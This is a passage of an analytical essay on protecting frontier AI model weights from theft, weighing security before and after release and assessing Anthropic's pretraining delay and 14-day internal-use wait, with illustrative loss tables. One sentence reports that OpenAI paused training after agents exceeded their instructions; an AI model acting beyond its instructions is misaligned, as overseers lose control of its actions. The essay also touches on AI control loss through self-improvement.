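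Anthropic could therefore be slightly below SL3 and still meet its own ASL-3 standard, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, while ASL-3 doesn't require protection against sophisticated ones. Anthropic is far below SL4, the level it recommends for models that could automate AI research. It thinks such models could arrive within weeks of the Financial Times report.

OpenAI is harder to judge because it has published less about which attackers its controls can stop. In September, it found its safeguards for Astra sufficient. But if the reported grade is right and still current, a model that OpenAI rates Critical for hacking is not reliably protected against state hackers. The reviews might predate the stronger weight protection and encryption OpenAI announced in August, in which case they would understate its current security.

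Other evidence suggests that the companies' defences have ordinary weaknesses. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. A company at SL3 should be able to resist a team of ten professionals. But breaking into a company's systems is easier than reaching its weights, so the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI is below SL3. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the newsletter writer attacksurfaceai put frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. According to the same post, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

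EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the reported grades apply to whole companies. The grades don't show whether either company protects its unreleased models better than the ones it sells.

A state might also want the discoveries a model helps make, not only its weights. On 2 December, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A spy who copied those discoveries would not need the model that helped make them, and a duty to protect "unreleased model weights" would not cover the theft.

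### Anthropic's new limits on release and internal use

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

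Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model but doesn't protect its weights from theft. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes. The company could use those two weeks to test the model and restrict access to its weights before most staff use it. A thief could still take a checkpoint during training, before the wait begins.

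## Should security effort concentrate on the period before release?

A developer should guard a model most strictly before release, but shouldn't relax much on launch day. A month of protection usually prevents more loss before release than after. But a model is normally on sale for longer than it is unreleased, so the total loss after release can be just as large.

### Expected loss before and after release

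The expected loss in any period is the monthly chance of theft, times the length of the period in months, times the average value of what the thief takes. The values come from the earlier worked example, in which the model is released at month 2, an equal open-weight model appears at month 8, and *a* is the share of the weights' value available through the API.

Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a month throughout and *a* is 0.5. The value of a theft falls steadily from 5 units at month 0 to 3 at month 2, an average of 4. It then falls to nothing by month 8, an average of 1.5. The expected losses are:

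- Before release: 0.01 × 2 × 4 = 0.08 units
- After release: 0.01 × 6 × 1.5 = 0.09 units

The total after release is slightly larger, but it covers three times as many months. Perfect protection for one month would therefore save 0.04 units before release and only 0.015 afterwards.

| Share available through the API (*a*) | Loss before release | Loss after release | Loss per month, before and after | Loss after release if the chance doubles to 2% |
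|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 and 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 and 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.016 and 0.003 | 0.036 |

When *a* is 0.9, most of the loss comes before release, even though that period is much shorter. But this row best describes an ordinary business, which is unlikely to break into a data centre. The first two rows come closer to describing states and serious criminals.

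The last column matters because serving customers puts copies of the weights in more places. If the monthly chance of theft doubles on release day, the total loss is larger after release in every row, but a month of protection is still worth more before release. For a month to be worth the same in both periods, the chance would have to be 2.7 times as high after release with *a* at 0.5, or 5.3 times as high with *a* at 0.9. Going from one hosting company to four, each with the same risk, would roughly quadruple the chance. That increase falls between the two thresholds, so the answer would then depend on the thief.

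The speed at which others catch up changes the totals even more. The next table keeps *a* at 0.5 and the chance at 1%:

| Months from release to an equal open-weight model | Loss before release | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

A three-month lead is close to the recent estimate for general ability, and a six-month lead is close to the estimates for cybersecurity. A twelve-month lead is probably too long. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer with a long lead therefore has more reason to keep guarding its released models, while one whose rivals are close behind can reasonably put more of its effort into the period before release.

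These calculations use the value to the thief as a stand-in for the harm to everyone else. That probably understates the case for early protection against hackers, because software makers are least prepared before release. The 1% figure is also invented, and nobody has published a real one for either period. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants auditors to use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights. If auditors attacked both a training cluster and a public service, the results would at least show which is easier to break into.

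### Spending where it prevents the most loss

A developer with a limited budget should choose the measures that prevent the most loss per unit of cost, even when other measures would protect more valuable weights. The costs below are invented, but they reflect the earlier findings that isolation is easier before release and that a fixed set of approved programs suits a public service better. The losses again assume a 1% monthly chance and *a* = 0.5.

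| Measure | When | Cut in the chance of theft | Loss removed | Cost | Loss removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the machines | Before release | Half | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Isolating the machines | After release | Half | 0.045 | 18 | 0.0025 |
| Letting only approved programs use the weights | Before release | Half | 0.04 | 8 | 0.005 |
| Letting only approved programs use the weights | After release | Half | 0.045 | 3 | 0.015 |
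| Repairing a shared login system | Both periods | A fifth | 0.034 | 1 | 0.034 |

Of the five measures, the login repair removes the least loss in total but the most per unit spent, so the developer should do it first. Isolation before release comes next, followed by approved programs after release. A developer that considered only the value of the weights would have spent 8 units on approved programs before release, when researchers are still changing their programs every day, and nothing on the public service.

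Anthropic has done a good deal of the first kind of work. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's essay, that Anthropic's own models found many of these issues. The total is weak evidence of how much harder theft has become, since one flaw that helps an attacker reach the weights can matter more than thousands elsewhere. But fixing a shared system protects every model that depends on it, released or not.

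### The case for concentrating on unreleased models

The main reason to concentrate security effort before release is that the weights are worth more then. The example probably understates the difference because it leaves out lasting research gains, which could be large. ABC News reports that METR estimated Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

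Fewer people also need access to a model before its release. Some must train and test it, but most of the company can use an older model for a few more weeks. Anthropic recently took advantage of this when it "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it improved its monitoring and controls, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic could not have cut off most of a released model's users without withdrawing a product they had paid for.

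However, a developer gives up most of this advantage if all its engineers get the new model in its first week, and developers have strong commercial reasons to give them early access.

Delay is also easier to accept before release. Taking a training cluster offline for a day of repairs makes some experiments late, whereas every customer notices when a public service goes offline. Long delays are still a problem, however. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A security measure that takes a week is therefore much easier to justify than one that uses up a quarter of the company's lead.

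### Four objections

A released model and its unreleased successor depend on many of the same systems and people. An engineer who maintains the public service may also be able to log in to a training cluster, and the same program may load both models' weights onto servers. If the developer neglects the security of the public service, an intruder can break in there and then reach the systems that hold the unreleased model.

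This is a good reason to repair shared systems first, and to be slow to relax any rule that covers both released and unreleased models. It is a weaker argument against extra protection for an unreleased model kept on separate machines. The more completely a developer isolates those machines, with different logins and administrators, the less a break-in on the public side helps an attacker reach the unreleased model.

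A patient intruder could also get in after a release, when the developer is less watchful, and wait for the next model. Suppose an intruder gets in at month 5 of the example, when the weights are worth 1.5 units, and the next model's weights will be ready in a month and worth 5. If copying the old weights would reveal the intruder, waiting is worth more on average when the chance of staying hidden is above 30%. Monitoring that has a 5% chance of finding the intruder each day leaves a 21% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, so taking the old weights at once is worth more. If the daily chance is only 2%, the chance of staying hidden rises to 55%, and waiting is worth more.

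Because an intruder can break in early and wait for a new model, monitoring has to be equally good all year. A developer can still reserve its strictest barriers for the unreleased model. It can also replace keys and rebuild machines before each new model arrives, which removes access that an intruder gained earlier, even if nobody knew about it.

A developer like Anthropic almost always has an unreleased model to protect, because there is always a next one. Security staff who planned to work hard before each launch and rest afterwards would get little rest, and they can't treat every week as an emergency.

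That objection holds against raising security before each release and relaxing it afterward, but not against concentrating security on particular machines. A developer could keep one permanent high-security cluster and move each new model into it. The cluster's staff would follow the same routine every month, whichever model it held.

The last objection is harder to answer. Released weights may still be the best that anyone can steal. When Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, it may not have had a better finished model. An unreleased model can also be no better than a released one. A rule based on release would have protected Anthropic's Model 1 more strictly than Fable 5, although a thief would have gained about as much from either.

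### Always protecting the most capable model

A middle policy would give the strictest protection to the developer's most capable model, both before and after release, until the developer trained a better one. Suppose strict protection cuts the monthly chance of theft from 1% to 0.2%, with *a* still at 0.5. The table shows how much expected loss each policy would prevent for one model. The last column assumes that strict protection only halves the chance of theft once the model is on a public service.

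| How long strict protection lasts | Loss prevented if it works equally well after release | Loss prevented if it only halves the chance after release |
|---|---|---|
| Until release | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Until a better model exists, one month after release | 0.086 | 0.078 |
| Until a better model exists, three months after release | 0.118 | 0.098 |
| Until anyone can download an equal model | 0.136 | 0.109 |

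If the next model follows within a month, the middle policy adds fairly little. If it takes three months, the policy prevents about 50% to 80% more loss than protection that ends at release. So the policy matters most for developers whose next model is late, including those that delayed it on purpose.

The policy is more burdensome than protection that ends on launch day because it applies strict rules to a service with customers. Such a service can't run on an isolated network, but its machines can still have narrow interfaces, run only approved programs and have few administrators. A developer might offer its best model through fewer cloud companies and accept occasional capacity shortages.

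Ranking models by ability also creates a problem when two are close together, as Anthropic's Model 2 and Mythos 5 are on the company's general index. If Model 2 had the best protection and Mythos 5 had noticeably less, a thief would steal Mythos 5 and give up very little ability. The developer can avoid this by strictly protecting every model that is clearly better than anything people can download. This rule, shown in the last row of the table, would require strict protection for several models at a time. The EU's code of practice already uses a similar test for when protection can end.

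Anthropic seems to be moving towards something like the middle policy. It now requires highly restricted computing environments for both training and running its most sensitive frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). "Most sensitive" suggests that the rule depends on what a model can do, not on whether it is for sale. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is also replacing third-party parts of its software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. This prevents attacks through the suppliers of those parts, but new code has its own flaws, and fewer outsiders will have looked for them.

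### Delaying the next model

A developer can change when the period before release begins instead of protecting it more strictly. Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026 but has postponed this until at least January 2027. Lotz reports that the company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks mainly to gain time to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay. EconoTimes notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research.

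The delay gives Anthropic time to improve its security before there are new weights to steal. It also freed people to do the work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it planned to move more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads. If this work halved the monthly chance of theft in the example, the expected loss over the eight months would fall from 0.17 to 0.085 units.

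A delay can reduce the loss even if security doesn't improve, because competitors keep working. Suppose the new model arrives six weeks late but the open-weight model that matches it arrives on schedule. The thief then has six fewer weeks to benefit, and the expected loss falls to about 0.12 units. But the developer also gives up part of the lead that made the weights valuable, so it is unlikely to choose delay as a security measure. The reduction would also be smaller if competitors slowed down too. According to Deutscher, OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

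The delay does not directly protect models that already exist. Model 2, the released models and all their saved checkpoints can still be stolen, although they benefit from repairs to shared systems.

OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year came when the weights already existed, so each gave a thief more time to reach them before release. Postponing pretraining avoids that problem. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, quoted OpenAI as saying it paused in August because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI was responding mainly to what its models could do and had done,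 not to a theft.

| Change in timing | Do the new weights exist during the delay? | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining later | No | Allows repairs before there is anything new to steal |
| Pausing in the middle of training | Yes, as checkpoints | Lengthens exposure, unless the time goes into protecting the weights |
| Limiting internal use | Yes | Leaves fewer logins for an intruder to steal |
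| Waiting before using the model for research | Yes | Little, unless fewer people and agents have access |
| Postponing general release | Yes | Keeps the weights at their most valuable for longer |

Postponing general release, as Anthropic is doing until its misuse classifiers improve, can increase the expected loss from theft even when it is the right way to prevent misuse. If the developer in the example released its model at month 4 instead of month 2, and the open-weight model still arrived at month 8, the expected loss would rise from 0.17 to 0.20 units when *a* is 0.5 and from 0.05 to 0.10 units when *a* is 0.9. A company that holds back a finished model should therefore protect the weights more strongly.

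### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, staff may still use the model for safety, security and alignment work. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, from accelerating out of control.

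The wait does very little to prevent theft. The weights exist throughout the 14 days, and a thief who copied them on the first day could start using them for research immediately, while the developer was still waiting.

The two-week wait could help indirectly if Anthropic also kept most staff and agents away from the model during that time. In the earlier example, 1,000 people used a model for six weeks before release, a total of 6,000 person-weeks. If only 100 of them had access in the first two weeks, the total would be 4,200, or 30% less. But if the developer added the two weeks to the usual six, the total would be 6,200, slightly more than without the wait. Anthropic's rule limits what staff may use the model for, which doesn't by itself reduce the number of logins.

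Critics have mostly attacked the length of the wait. Amodei proposed that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times took the difference between that proposal and Anthropic's own shorter wait as a sign that AI companies are under pressure to balance safety against investors' demands. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

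Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that point by 84 days, and he considers even this estimate optimistic. He wants companies that might destroy the world to stop without waiting for their competitors. Mowshowitz makes a broader criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic hopes to set an example that its competitors will follow, but he considers its standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its racing ahead encourages others to race.

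Both are mainly concerned with losing control of AI, and a longer wait might well help with that, but it would create a new problem if the model were stolen. Under a 90-day wait, a rival that stole the model on the first day could use the developer's best research tool for three months before the developer was allowed to, although the rival would still need enough computing power to benefit. A longer wait therefore requires better security.

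The same difficulty affects Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A company can use its lead over those states to slow down only if they can't copy its weights. Security good enough to keep a state from stealing the weights would therefore make a longer wait much easier to justify, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have it.

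Parekh says that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January, but it will judge its own progress.
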